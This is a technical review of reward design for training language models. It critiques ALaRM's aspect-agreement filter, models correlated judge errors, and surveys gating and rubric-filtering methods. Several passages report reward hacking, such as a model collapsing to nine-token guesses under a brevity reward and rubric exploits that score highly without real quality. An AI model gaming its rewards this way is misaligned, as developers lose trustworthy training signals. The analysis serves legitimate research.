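The translation results are weaker. ALaRM took between 51.7% and 52.9% of the wins against each of the other three methods when UltraRM scored the outputs, and the spreads were small enough to make this slight advantage real. Its share was between 51.0% and 52.2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the outside evaluator, judged 3,000 test examples, but the spreads of 1.7 to 3.1 were too large to show a reliable advantage.

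The grammar results are the strangest. ALaRM had the lower grammar error rate in 57.80% ± 4.29 of its comparisons with the holistic-only model, excluding ties, yet both models had the same mean error rate, 1.203%. Translation length may explain some of this. If two translations of the same sentence each contain one error, the longer one has the lower error rate and wins, and ALaRM's translations were slightly longer. The mean error rate did not improve, as one would expect if the grammar reward acted mainly as a bonus for passing the threshold.

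Lai and colleagues did not run a simple control that would have tested that explanation. The control would give every response above the threshold the same bonus, equal to the average aspect reward, regardless of the response's grammar or factuality. If the results were as good as ALaRM's, the choice of aspect would have made no difference.

### The rejected aspect that did better

To test the filter itself, Lai and colleagues trained separate models with each candidate aspect in the selected one's place and compared them with one another. In question answering, the two evaluators gave very different rankings:

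| Aspect used in ALaRM | Average win rate by UltraRM | Average win rate by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality (selected) | 51.93% ± 1.66 | 54.74% ± 0.70 |
| Relevance | 46.89% ± 0.72 | 55.44% ± 1.12 |
| Completeness | 49.51% ± 0.82 | 44.97% ± 1.52 |
| Length | 51.67% ± 0.22 | 44.84% ± 1.32 |

Relevance, which the filter had rejected, ranked last by UltraRM's scores and first by GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Length ranked a close second by UltraRM's and last by GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Scores varied too little between seeds to explain either reversal. Factuality is the only aspect that did well by both measures.

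In the direct comparison with the factuality model, the outside evaluator gave the relevance model a win rate of 51.05% ± 1.01. This is compatible with no difference, especially as all three runs used the same 948 test questions. The safe conclusion is that relevance, which the filter discarded, was about as useful as factuality, which it kept. On their project page, Lai and colleagues say that the selected rewards show "leading performance" by both evaluators. This is fair for factuality if "leading" means near the top, but it leaves out that relevance did about as well.

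The ALaRM paper acknowledges the conflicting scores and attributes them to flaws in the holistic reward, which it leaves out of scope. If that explanation is right, the same flaws affect the filter. It may have dropped relevance because UltraRM judges it poorly, in which case the experiment would be a small example of the method's main risk.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-3.5 Turbo has its own biases and Lai and colleagues had no human ratings to show which evaluator was right. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have overrated something that the relevance reward encouraged.

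The different sizes of the rewards are another complication. The relevance model scores parts of sentences, giving 0.3 to a good part and −0.3 to a bad one. The sigmoid turns these into 0.57 and 0.43, so a bad part still gets three quarters as much as a good one. Above the threshold, an answer with eight such parts, six of them good, would gain 4.3 from relevance, while a four-sentence answer with three true sentences would gain 2.2 from factuality. Completeness and length each give one score for the whole answer. If Lai and colleagues put these scores through the same sigmoid, as their description suggests, neither could add more than 1.

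GPT-3.5 Turbo's ranking of the four aspects matches the order of their bonus sizes: relevance, factuality, then completeness and length almost level. The ablation therefore varied both the aspect the model learned from and the size of the bonus. Translation has the same problem, since the grammar component is worth about 18 and each alternative at most about 1. Scaling all the candidates to the same average total before comparing them would have separated the two effects.

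### Selecting and scoring with the same judge

UltraRM's verdicts favour the selected aspect in both tasks, but this result was likely from the start. The filter picks the aspect that best agrees with UltraRM, training rewards responses that score well on both, and the evaluation compares models by UltraRM's verdicts. An aspect that agreed with UltraRM only because both had the same bias would pass all three stages. The UltraRM column can therefore show that the two are compatible during training, which was part of the aim, but not that the filter finds aspects that make responses better.

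Only the outside evaluator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, provides independent evidence about the filter. In question answering, it rated factuality about ten points higher than completeness and length but no higher than relevance. In translation, it gave grammar 50.61% ± 1.62, readability 50.59% ± 1.06, length 50.14% and language confidence 48.66%. The translation scores don't distinguish the selected aspect from the best of those left out. The evidence therefore supports the filter only in question answering, where it excluded two weak aspects, completeness and length, but also excluded a good one, relevance.

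Lai and colleagues introduced the filter to deal with rewards that conflict when a developer combines them, but they tested each aspect separately. No run used all four question-answering rewards with the threshold, or even factuality and relevance together. Their weighted-sum baseline contained only the judge's score and the aspect that the filter had selected. The experiments therefore do not show whether dropping conflicting rewards is better than keeping them.

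There are reasons to think that factuality and relevance belong together. In Wu and colleagues' experiments each limited the side effects of the other. Chen and colleagues, whose early factuality run produced the true but irrelevant facts about immigration law, settled on a reward that combines accuracy, detail and relevance:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if better than the reference answer, otherwise 0)

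F is the number of supported claims in the answer, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ are weights. The last term is the overall comparison with a reference answer written by the original model. Malformed answers get −1.

Nothing in this formula rewards a false claim. An answer with eight claims, all true, scores 0.89 on the first term. Adding a false claim lowers that to 0.80 and leaves the second term unchanged. The logarithm makes each extra true claim add less than the one before, so the reward for length tapers off. The overall judge is one of three components in this formula and is not used to exclude the others.

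### What later methods kept

No direct replication of ALaRM's selection rule seems to have appeared by late 2026. Some later papers cite the method in passing, including *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), which concerns the behaviour of agents. ALaRM's threshold, however, is closely related to several recent methods that make secondary rewards conditional on success at the main task. Their developers usually call this gating.

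*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends it for training search agents. The main reward is F1, a measure of how well the agent's answer matches the correct one, and the secondary rewards cover things like citing evidence and avoiding redundant searches:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (sum of the secondary rewards)

The secondary rewards have no effect when F1 is 0 and count at 73% of their value when F1 is 1. The sigmoid here affects only the gate, so penalties in the secondary rewards stay negative. ALaRM instead applied the sigmoid to the aspect scores, which gave false sentences a positive reward.

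The case for a gate over a weighted sum is strongest when a model can easily earn the secondary reward without doing the task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. When the two rewards were averaged, the model stopped reasoning and wrote a nine-token guess. It solved 22% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 63% for a model trained on correctness alone. When brevity was given only a tenth of the weight, the model still solved only 21%.

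A small weight on brevity fails because GRPO's normalisation magnifies small reward gaps. If every answer in the group for a hard problem is wrong, a short one still gets a full-sized advantage, however small the weight. Li and colleagues instead gave wrong answers no reward, correct but long answers half the reward, and correct and short answers the full reward. The model then solved 58% of problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than after correctness-only training.

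ALaRM's weighted-sum model did not collapse in this way, presumably because neither UltraRM nor the factuality model gives high scores to an empty template. The advantage of ALaRM's gate over a sum was correspondingly small. Li and colleagues could also base their gate on checking each answer against a known solution, while ALaRM's threshold relies on a judge, so the judge's errors affect which responses get credit for factuality.

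Li and colleagues also tested which reward should be the anchor. They trained a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measured how far its outputs had drifted, per token, from the original model's. They chose the reward that caused the least drift, because they reasoned that a reward with an easy loophole pulls the model towards very unusual outputs. This test selected correctness in every setting they tried. They caution that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the developer wants, but ALaRM has no equivalent test for its judge.

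The method most similar to the agreement test appears in *CONCUR*, by Leng, Si and colleagues (2026). They trained models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing. Each task had a primary reward, such as correctness or the share of written criteria that a response met, and a gated length reward. Writing also had a gated reward-model score. Dropping all the gated rewards raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3, so keeping or dropping them for both tasks would hurt one of the two.

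The alternative, CONCUR, keeps every secondary reward but edits its scores within each group of responses so that they never contradict the primary reward's order. Suppose three responses have primary scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and standardised length scores of 0.80, −1.12 and 0.32. The length reward ranks the first response above the second, which contradicts the primary reward, so CONCUR replaces both of their length scores with the average, −0.16, and leaves the third at 0.32. ALaRM's threshold protects the judge's order less well, because above the threshold the aspect can still overturn it, as it did for answers X and Y.

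Ranking is harder when several responses all have the highest possible primary score, because only the secondary rewards can separate them. One version of the method, CONCUR-T, always ignores the secondary rewards in this case. The other, CONCUR-A, uses an agreement test much like ALaRM's. It looks at pairs of passing responses with different primary scores, and subtracts the share on which the secondary reward disagrees with the primary from the share on which it agrees. If this difference averages more than two standard errors above zero, CONCUR-A lets the secondary reward rank the top responses. The test accumulates evidence from every batch since training began, whereas ALaRM measures agreement once, on the starting model.

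Measuring during training can reveal conflicts between rewards that a check on the starting model would miss. Leng and colleagues tracked how much of each secondary reward's signal contradicted the primary reward's ordering during ordinary training. That share grew to more than half for both secondary rewards in the writing task.

The agreement test added little. Across 15 benchmarks, both versions scored more than four points above ordinary training on all three models, and they finished within a point of each other. The test probably did harm in one case, Qwen3-8B's coding tasks. The length reward's net agreement there was barely above zero, but with enough data even a tiny positive value passes. CONCUR-A used length to rank the top responses at almost every step and scored 2.4 points below CONCUR-T on coding. A developer who sets a cut-off on the inconsistency rate should therefore require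 a useful amount of agreement, not just a statistically significant one.

The writing part of this experiment is the closest to ALaRM, because a language-model judge decided which criteria each response met. Leng and colleagues note that their method makes the secondary rewards follow that judge, whose preferences the reward model may share. The gains on writing were smaller when a judge from a different model family scored the same responses.

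## What agreement with the judge shows about an aspect

Developers can easily measure how often an aspect agrees with the judge, but they need to know whether including the aspect in the reward will lead to better responses. How well the agreement rate predicts this depends on which pairs the judge and the aspect each get wrong. In this section, a signal's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it ranks the truly better response higher, and the examples have no ties.

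### Independent errors

Suppose the judge is right with probability a and the aspect with probability b, and an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. A pair has only one wrong answer, so the two signals agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the judge is right on 70% of pairs, an aspect with an accuracy of 0.8 agrees with it on 62% and an aspect with an accuracy of 0.6 agrees on 54%, so the filter ranks the two correctly. Each extra point of aspect accuracy adds 2a − 1 points of agreement, where a is the judge's accuracy, or 0.4 points here. If the judge is no better than chance, every aspect agrees with it on 50% of pairs. If the judge is worse than chance, the most accurate aspect agrees with it least.

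A weak judge also makes good and bad aspects hard to tell apart. The overall preference model in Wu and colleagues' experiment was 57% accurate. With a judge at that accuracy, the gap between the two aspects' rates of agreement with the judge shrinks from 8 points to 3.

Even a perfect aspect would agree with a judge that is 70% accurate on only 70% of pairs, because it would disagree whenever the judge is wrong. If an aspect's errors are independent of the judge's, the aspect cannot agree with a better-than-chance judge more often than the judge is right. A higher agreement rate is therefore evidence that the two share errors.

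### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

The rate at which an aspect agrees with the judge isn't enough to determine how accurate either one is. An agreement rate of 62% is consistent with a judge that is 70% accurate and an aspect that is 80% accurate, but also with the reverse, or with a judge at 90% and an aspect at 65%.

The same problem arises in medicine, where several observers may record different answers for one patient. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answer. The algorithm alternates between using the current error rates to work out how likely each answer is to be true and using those probabilities to update the error rates.

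For pairwise preferences with independent errors, a third signal makes the problem solvable by hand. Twice the agreement rate minus one equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), so three signals give three equations. Suppose the judge agrees with one aspect on 62% of pairs and with another on 54%, and the aspects agree with each other on 56%. The three products are 0.24, 0.08 and 0.12. For the judge:

(2a − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.16

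This gives a = 0.7, assuming the judge is better than chance. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the aspects. A developer with several candidate aspects could therefore estimate the judge's accuracy too, instead of treating the judge as the standard.

With only two signals, the developer needs extra structure. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses Hui and Walter's classical solution, which compares two groups of cases whose true answers have different base rates.

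All these calculations assume that the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. If the judge and both aspects favour long responses, the method may treat length as part of the true answer and produce high accuracy estimates for all three. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) extends the model to groups of raters with related errors, but notes that its parameters are in general not identifiable, so different values can fit the same data.

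### Shared errors

Suppose again that the judge is 70% accurate, and that an aspect is 60% accurate because it is wrong whenever the judge is wrong and on another 10% of pairs. The two disagree only on that 10%, so they agree on 90% of pairs. The filter would choose this aspect over one that was 80% accurate with independent errors, which would agree with the judge on 62% of pairs, and even over a perfect one, which would agree on 70%.

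Partial overlap has a smaller effect, which depends on the correlation ρ between the two signals' errors, counting each error as 1 and each correct choice as 0:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

For the judge with 70% accuracy, this gives:

| Error correlation with the judge | Agreement of the 80% accurate aspect | Agreement of the 60% accurate aspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 54% |
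| 0.2 | 69% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 81% |

If both aspects' errors are equally correlated with the judge's, the better aspect still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. The order can reverse if the worse aspect's errors are more correlated with the judge's. When the better aspect's errors are independent of the judge's, a correlation of 0.18 between the worse aspect's errors and the judge's is enough to reverse it.

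### How often language models make the same mistakes

Correlations of this size are common between language-model judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how judges' errors correlated on pairs of responses that had trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91–93% of pairs in RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a set of safety comparisons, the same three models averaged 71% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.60. These figures are close to those in the last row of the table.

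These figures compare one overall judge with another, so they are only a rough guide to how an overall judge compares with a scorer for a single aspect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares verdicts on individual criteria from three language-model judges and Jev, a classifier that outputs probabilities without writing any reasoning. When Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

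Part of this overlap may be harmless for the filter. On six of the seven sets of multi-level ratings, Jev and all the language-model judges gave lower ratings on average than people did. If two judges are equally strict with every response, their absolute ratings share errors, but the strictness cancels out when they compare two responses, whereas mistakes about which response is better don't cancel out.

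Using judges from different companies doesn't remove the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench data, the leading models' errors correlated at 0.42 on average across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. A developer who wants an independent check on the judge might therefore do better with a weaker scorer, but that scorer's independence would itself lower its rate of agreement with the judge.

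Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that the most accurate models shared the most errors, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for questions about Colombian law.

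Statistical correction recovers little of the accuracy that a panel of judges loses to shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Statistical methods, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of nine independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct labels.

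### Where shared errors come from

Length and style are obvious causes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five features that can sway reward models: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. An aspect scorer can depend on the same features. As with greedy answers, a shared preference raises agreement by itself. If the judge and an aspect each prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs and are otherwise unrelated, they agree on 58% of pairs, more than the 54% for the aspect with 60% accuracy and independent errors.

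A judge's preference for length can also affect its agreement with written criteria. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a training experiment in which criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the total weight. Longer responses to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria, but length showed no such link with criteria that required something to be absent. A judge that favoured long responses would therefore probably agree more with the criteria that required something to be present, whatever their merits.

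A judge and an aspect scorer trained on overlapping data can make the same factual errors. Kim and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. A factuality scorer that checks claims from memory may therefore accept the same false claims as the judge. A scorer that checks claims against a supplied document is more likely to catch the false ones and disagree with the judge.

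An aspect scorer may also respond to overall quality instead of the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this a halo effect in human raters. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-Ended Image Quality Perception* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures it in image scoring with the "holistic override rate", the share of images that people rated 3 or lower out of 5 on some aspect but the scorer rated 4 or higher.

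Tang and colleagues used 180 generated images and six unusual aspects, including consistent lighting and "tactile satisfaction" (how pleasant the surfaces look to touch). People gave 81 images a low rating on the relevant aspect. Q-Align, a model built to score overall image quality, rated 36 of these at 4 or higher, an override rate of 44.4%. On tactile satisfaction and the liveliness of portraits, the rate was 58.8%. Their own method, which replaces each aspect with a list of concrete visual questions, had a rate of 8.6%.

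A lenient scorer would also have a high override rate, with or without a halo effect. Tang and colleagues' method also fitted its scores to a range set by two human-rated images, which may explain part of the improvement. Leniency is a weaker explanation for the correlations. On consistent lighting, the scores of ImageReward, a model of people's overall preferences, correlated at −0.46 with the human ratings, though on only 30 images. Being too generous to every image couldn't reverse their order.

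The agreement filter favours aspect scorers that mostly measure general quality instead of their aspect. For example, a "factuality" score that mostly reflects general polish will agree with a judge that also rewards polish. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that language-model judges scored on Arena-Hard Auto, a chat benchmark. By the arcsine relation, scores with a correlation of 0.93 put about 88% of pairs in the same order, so a filter could hardly tell such criteria apart.

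Scoring each aspect in a separate request can reduce the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had language models mark Brazilian school essays on five competencies. Marking each competency separately roughly halved the median halo measure, from 0.31 to 0.16. The study found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than trained human raters, so human aspect scores need the same check. Separate requests would probably also lower each aspect's agreement with an overall judge. A developer who relied on the agreement rate could mistake the weaker halo effect for a loss of quality.

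### Useful information the judge lacks

An aspect can be accurate, share no errors with the judge and still fail the filter. Suppose a response's true quality is A + B, where A and B are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. A might be clarity and B factual accuracy. If the judge responds only to A, it picks the better response in 75% of pairs. An exact measure of B agrees with the judge on only 50% of pairs, so the filter drops it. Yet adding that measure to the judge's score would give a perfect measure of quality.

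The table compares four aspects that a developer might add to this judge's score with equal weight. The half-noise measure of B contains as much random variation as real information about B, and the pure noise varies as much as A does.

| Aspect | Agreement with the judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when added to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of A | 90% | 73% | 75% |
| Exact measure of B | 50% | 75% | 100% |
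| Half-noise measure of B | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Pure noise | 50% | 50% | 67% |

The near-copy passes the filter easily and adds nothing. The other three each agree with the judge on 50% of pairs, so no cut-off on the agreement rate can separate them, even though one makes the total perfect, one improves it and one makes it worse. The half-noise measure is less accurate than the judge but still raises the total by five points, because it contains information the judge's score lacks.

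The filter does even worse if the two parts of quality trade off, as when a model with limited space may give up brevity for completeness. With a correlation of −0.3 between A and B, the exact measure of B agrees with the judge on only 40% of pairs, so it looks harmful even though adding it would still give a perfect score.

Relevance may be a real example. ALaRM rejected it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rated it at least as useful as factuality. Another example comes from *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), which describes grading web search results on exactness, coverage, topicality and fit with the context. Topicality was essential but not sufficient, and the final grade was more robust because the criteria complemented one another.

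*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten aspect judges to predict overall ratings of chat responses. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in the ratings, the average of all ten explained 50%, and a small network trained to combine them explained 58%. Part of the gain may come from averaging out noise. The ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, not from people.

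The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for safety-critical uses. They based their measure of importance on statistical significance, which reflects how clearly an aspect's effect shows up in the data, not how much the aspect matters. If few responses in the data are harmful, a harmlessness score can have little effect on the prediction.

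### The case for a stable signal

The last row of the table is the best argument for filtering. Adding the noise cuts accuracy from 75% to 67%, so a developer who can't tell a measure of B from noise may reasonably leave out both. Training can make the damage worse because it favors high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. A similar concern led Lai and colleagues to look for a stable "copilot" for the judge.

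An aspect's accuracy can't differ from the judge's by more than the inconsistency rate, however their errors are related, because one can be right where the other is wrong only on pairs where they disagree. If the judge is right on 70% of pairs and they disagree on 10%, the aspect must be right on between 60% and 80%. The filter therefore excludes aspects that are much less accurate than the judge, but also any that are much more accurate. The inconsistency rate may change during training, so this limit on the difference in accuracy may not hold afterward.

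Adding more signals can also dilute a good one. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right on 84.2% of items, while a majority vote of all nine was right on 77.7%. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench test, adding five small open judges to six leading ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without them. Both results are for equally weighted votes. A developer who instead gives a doubtful aspect a small weight loses less if it is noise and keeps some of the benefit if it isn't.

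The argument for stability also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the judge and an aspect are both noisy measures of true quality, each right on 75% of pairs. If their noise is independent, they agree on 67% of pairs, and their average is right on 80%. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, agreement rises to 77%, but the average's accuracy falls to 77%. If their noise is identical, they always agree, and the average is no better than the judge alone. Among equally accurate aspects, the one that agrees most with the judge therefore adds the least stability.

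Experiments with real judges show the same limit. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), found that combining several reward models reduced exploitation of reward errors but didn't eliminate it, because the models often shared systematic errors. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores from one judge made them more stable but not more accurate.

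ALaRM's reasoning also contains a tension. It starts from Wu and colleagues' evidence that judgments of single aspects are less noisy and more accurate than overall ones, but then discards aspects for contradicting an overall judge. If an aspect is more accurate than the judge about which response is better, it must be right on more than half of the pairs where they disagree. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 and independent errors, the aspect is right on 63% of those pairs, but the filter counts every disagreement against it.

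Part of the tension is that "accurate" can mean accurate about the aspect or accurate about overall quality. A factuality model may detect false sentences very well but still predict poorly which response is better overall, since a response can be entirely true and useless. Some check against overall quality is therefore reasonable. But in ALaRM, the judge that provides this check is the same noisy signal that the aspects were meant to improve.

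## Filtering written criteria by agreement with human preferences

A developer who doesn't trust a reward model to check aspects can use recorded human choices instead. Preference datasets label which of two responses an annotator chose, so a developer can test a written criterion against the labels before any training. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 for rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. Some tested each criterion separately, and others kept or discarded the rubric as a whole.

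### Testing each criterion separately

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests criteria meant for reuse across many prompts. For each of 1,000 preference pairs from a dataset, a language model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses differ. The method then groups similar criteria and rewrites each group as a single criterion. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, and 40 of the 711 each combined at least ten candidates.

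The basic version of the method picks about 20 criteria from this smaller pool, favouring ones that came up often and that differ from one another. A criterion that comes up often distinguishes the responses in many pairs, but it doesn't necessarily favour the response people prefer. In Roy and colleagues' example, two responses usually differ in length, but people may prefer the shorter one only about half the time. Some criteria also conflict. The set drawn from HH-RLHF includes one that favours asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous and another that favours completing tasks without asking the user for input.

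The filter therefore adds a test of direction. Roy and colleagues score the chosen and the rejected response on each criterion and calculate:

win rate = (pairs on which the chosen response scores higher) / (pairs to which the criterion applies)

A criterion is kept if its win rate reaches a set threshold and is otherwise dropped, with no attempt to reword it. If no scores are tied, the win rate is one minus the inconsistency rate, computed against the recorded human choice instead of the judge's verdict.

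Ties lower the win rate because they count only in the denominator. For example, a criterion against invented quotations might score the two responses differently in only 4% of pairs, but agree with the human preference in every one of those pairs. Its win rate would be 4%, so the rule, taken literally, would drop it. ALaRM's formula has the opposite fault and would give the same criterion a near-perfect score. Roy and colleagues score on a scale from 0 to 10, which should produce fewer exact ties than a yes-or-no check.

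Criteria that rarely apply are also hard to test. If a criterion applies to 3% of 1,000 pairs, its win rate depends on 30 comparisons, and an irrelevant criterion has an 18% chance of winning at least 60% of them.

### How much selection helped

Roy and colleagues ran the method on four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and a set of expert comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They gave the resulting criteria to three judges (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B) and measured how often each judge picked the response labelled as preferred in new pairs. They prompted each judge in two ways, either to give a verdict immediately or to score the responses on every criterion first.

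Selecting criteria raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. This tests the filter directly, since both versions draw on the same pool of criteria. The comparison with a judge given no criteria is less favorable. The table averages Roy and colleagues' results over five of the six combinations of judge and format. It omits one in which the judge without criteria often failed to return a usable verdict.

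| Dataset | No criteria | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.9% | 62.0% | 63.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 70.9% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, expert subset | 58.4% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 82.7% | 71.6% | 81.7% |
| Average | 68.7% | 65.1% | 68.5% |

The unselected criteria made the judges less accurate, and selection roughly restored their original accuracy. Most of the change came from UltraFeedback, where the unselected criteria lowered accuracy by 11 points and selection recovered 10. Selection added only about one point on each of the other three datasets. UltraFeedback's preferences came from a language model rather than people, so the evidence that selection helps with human preferences is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

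Some of the unselected UltraFeedback criteria could plausibly be harmful. One requires a response to use only information the user provided, which would penalize almost any informative answer.

The criteria contained useful information even before selection. Roy and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted the labels from DeepSeek-V3's scores on each criterion. On UltraFeedback, it was 80.4% accurate with the unselected criteria and 82.7% with the selected ones. When DeepSeek-V3 applied the same criteria itself, selection raised its accuracy from 73.4% to 82.7% in one format and from 70.4% to 83.3% in the other. A regression can give a misleading criterion a small or negative weight, while a judge told to follow a list tends to apply every item as written. Weighting the criteria may therefore give much of the benefit of dropping some of them.

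Selection also narrowed what the criteria covered. The average UltraFeedback prompt had 11.5 applicable criteria before selection and 6.8 after it. By one measure, the number of independent directions the scores span fell from 15 to 11. Some of this may come from ranking criteria by win rate instead of choosing them partly for diversity, but a preference filter would also have this effect if it favoured criteria that track general quality.

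Roy and colleagues compared their criteria with those from five other methods, four of which also derive criteria from preferences. They checked whether the criteria were well written, whether judges applied them consistently, how well they predicted preferences and how easy they were to exploit. No method led on every measure. Auto-Rubric, one of the five, had the highest average accuracy at 68.7%. But on UltraFeedback, an average of only 0.6 of its 20 criteria applied to each prompt, so its judges must have made most of their decisions there without help from the rubric. A judge's high accuracy with a rubric is therefore weak evidence that the rubric is good.

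### Why good criteria can still be easy to exploit

Recorded pairs show how a criterion works on ordinary responses, but training rewards whichever responses score highest, including kinds that rarely occur in the recorded data. For example, a criterion that rewards specific evidence may favor the response people preferred in most recorded pairs, because responses that appear to cite evidence usually do have some. During training, a model may learn to appear to cite evidence without having any, and the developer could not have foreseen this from the win rate.

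Roy and colleagues test for this by having one language model write responses intended to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scores them, and another model, which doesn't see the scores, checks whether the high-scoring ones are genuine. The exploit rate is the share of all attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and fail this check. For the unselected criteria, it was 46.4%.

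Selection by win rate reduced the exploit rate only to 43.2%. On UltraFeedback, where selection improved accuracy most, the exploit rate rose from 39.4% to 42.4%.

Agreement between judges doesn't protect against exploits either, because judges can all misread a criterion in the same way. On HH-RLHF, the criteria from two of the other methods, Inverse CAI and AgentEval, both scored about 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa. But the exploit rate was 68.7% for Inverse CAI and 29.5% for AgentEval.

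Roy and colleagues rewrote the criteria in a separate step to lower the exploit rate. A language model proposed seven kinds of edits, such as capping the score of any response with a false claim or giving no credit for code when the prompt didn't ask for any. The researchers accepted an edit only if it lowered the exploit rate on held-out examples. In the stricter version, the edit also had to preserve the consistency of the judges' scores on those examples.

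The stricter version cut the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the consistency requirement, the exploit rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. In both versions, the judges' accuracy on recorded preferences stayed within 0.2 points of 65.0%. Rewriting made the criteria harder to exploit but did not make them fit preferences better, while selection did almost the reverse.

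When Roy and colleagues applied the stricter rewriting to the selected criteria, about 38% of exploit attempts still succeeded on average over the four datasets. A stronger attacker might find more exploits.

These rates are approximate because the checking model makes mistakes. When it and three human annotators reviewed the same 42 high-scoring responses, the model flagged 22 as exploits. A majority of the annotators agreed on 16 of those and found three that it had missed. Roy and colleagues tested how well judges predict choices and resist deliberate attacks. They left training on the criteria to future work, so their results don't show whether a model trained that way writes better responses.

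### Keeping or dropping a whole rubric

Other methods write a new rubric for each prompt and test all its criteria together. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The model writes "hard rules" for the prompt's explicit requirements and "principles" for more general qualities that distinguish the better response. A judge then compares the responses using the whole rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric for that pair only if the verdict matches the label. If a prompt has more than two ranked responses, the rubric must also reproduce at least half of the pairwise orderings, the rate expected from guessing.

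Reproducing one label is a weak test of a rubric, because judges often pick the right response without one. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, judges without a rubric did so on about 83% of UltraFeedback pairs, so a rubric that had no effect on the judge would pass just as often. Liu, Xu and colleagues pair the highest-scoring UltraFeedback response with the lowest-scoring one, so their pairs are probably even easier to judge.

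The filter may select for easy pairs more than for good rubrics. It also tends to discard pairs on which the judge would contradict the label regardless of the rubric. Some of those labels are errors, but others reflect a quality that the annotator noticed and the judge missed. Comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the rubric over many similar prompts would better test what the rubric adds.

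Not all the labels in *OpenRubrics* come from people. Two reward models ranked the responses to its science and medical questions, and automatic checks determined which response was better for some instruction-following tasks. Where reward models supplied the labels, the filter again checks fine-grained criteria against holistic judges.

Liu, Xu and colleagues don't test the filter separately. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% on their reward-model benchmarks when they prompted it to write a rubric and judge with it. Their models of the same size, fine-tuned on the filtered data, averaged 70.1%. The 12.4-point gain combines the effects of the rubric-writing method, the filter and the fine-tuning. Training another version on the unfiltered rubrics would have shown how much the filter contributed.

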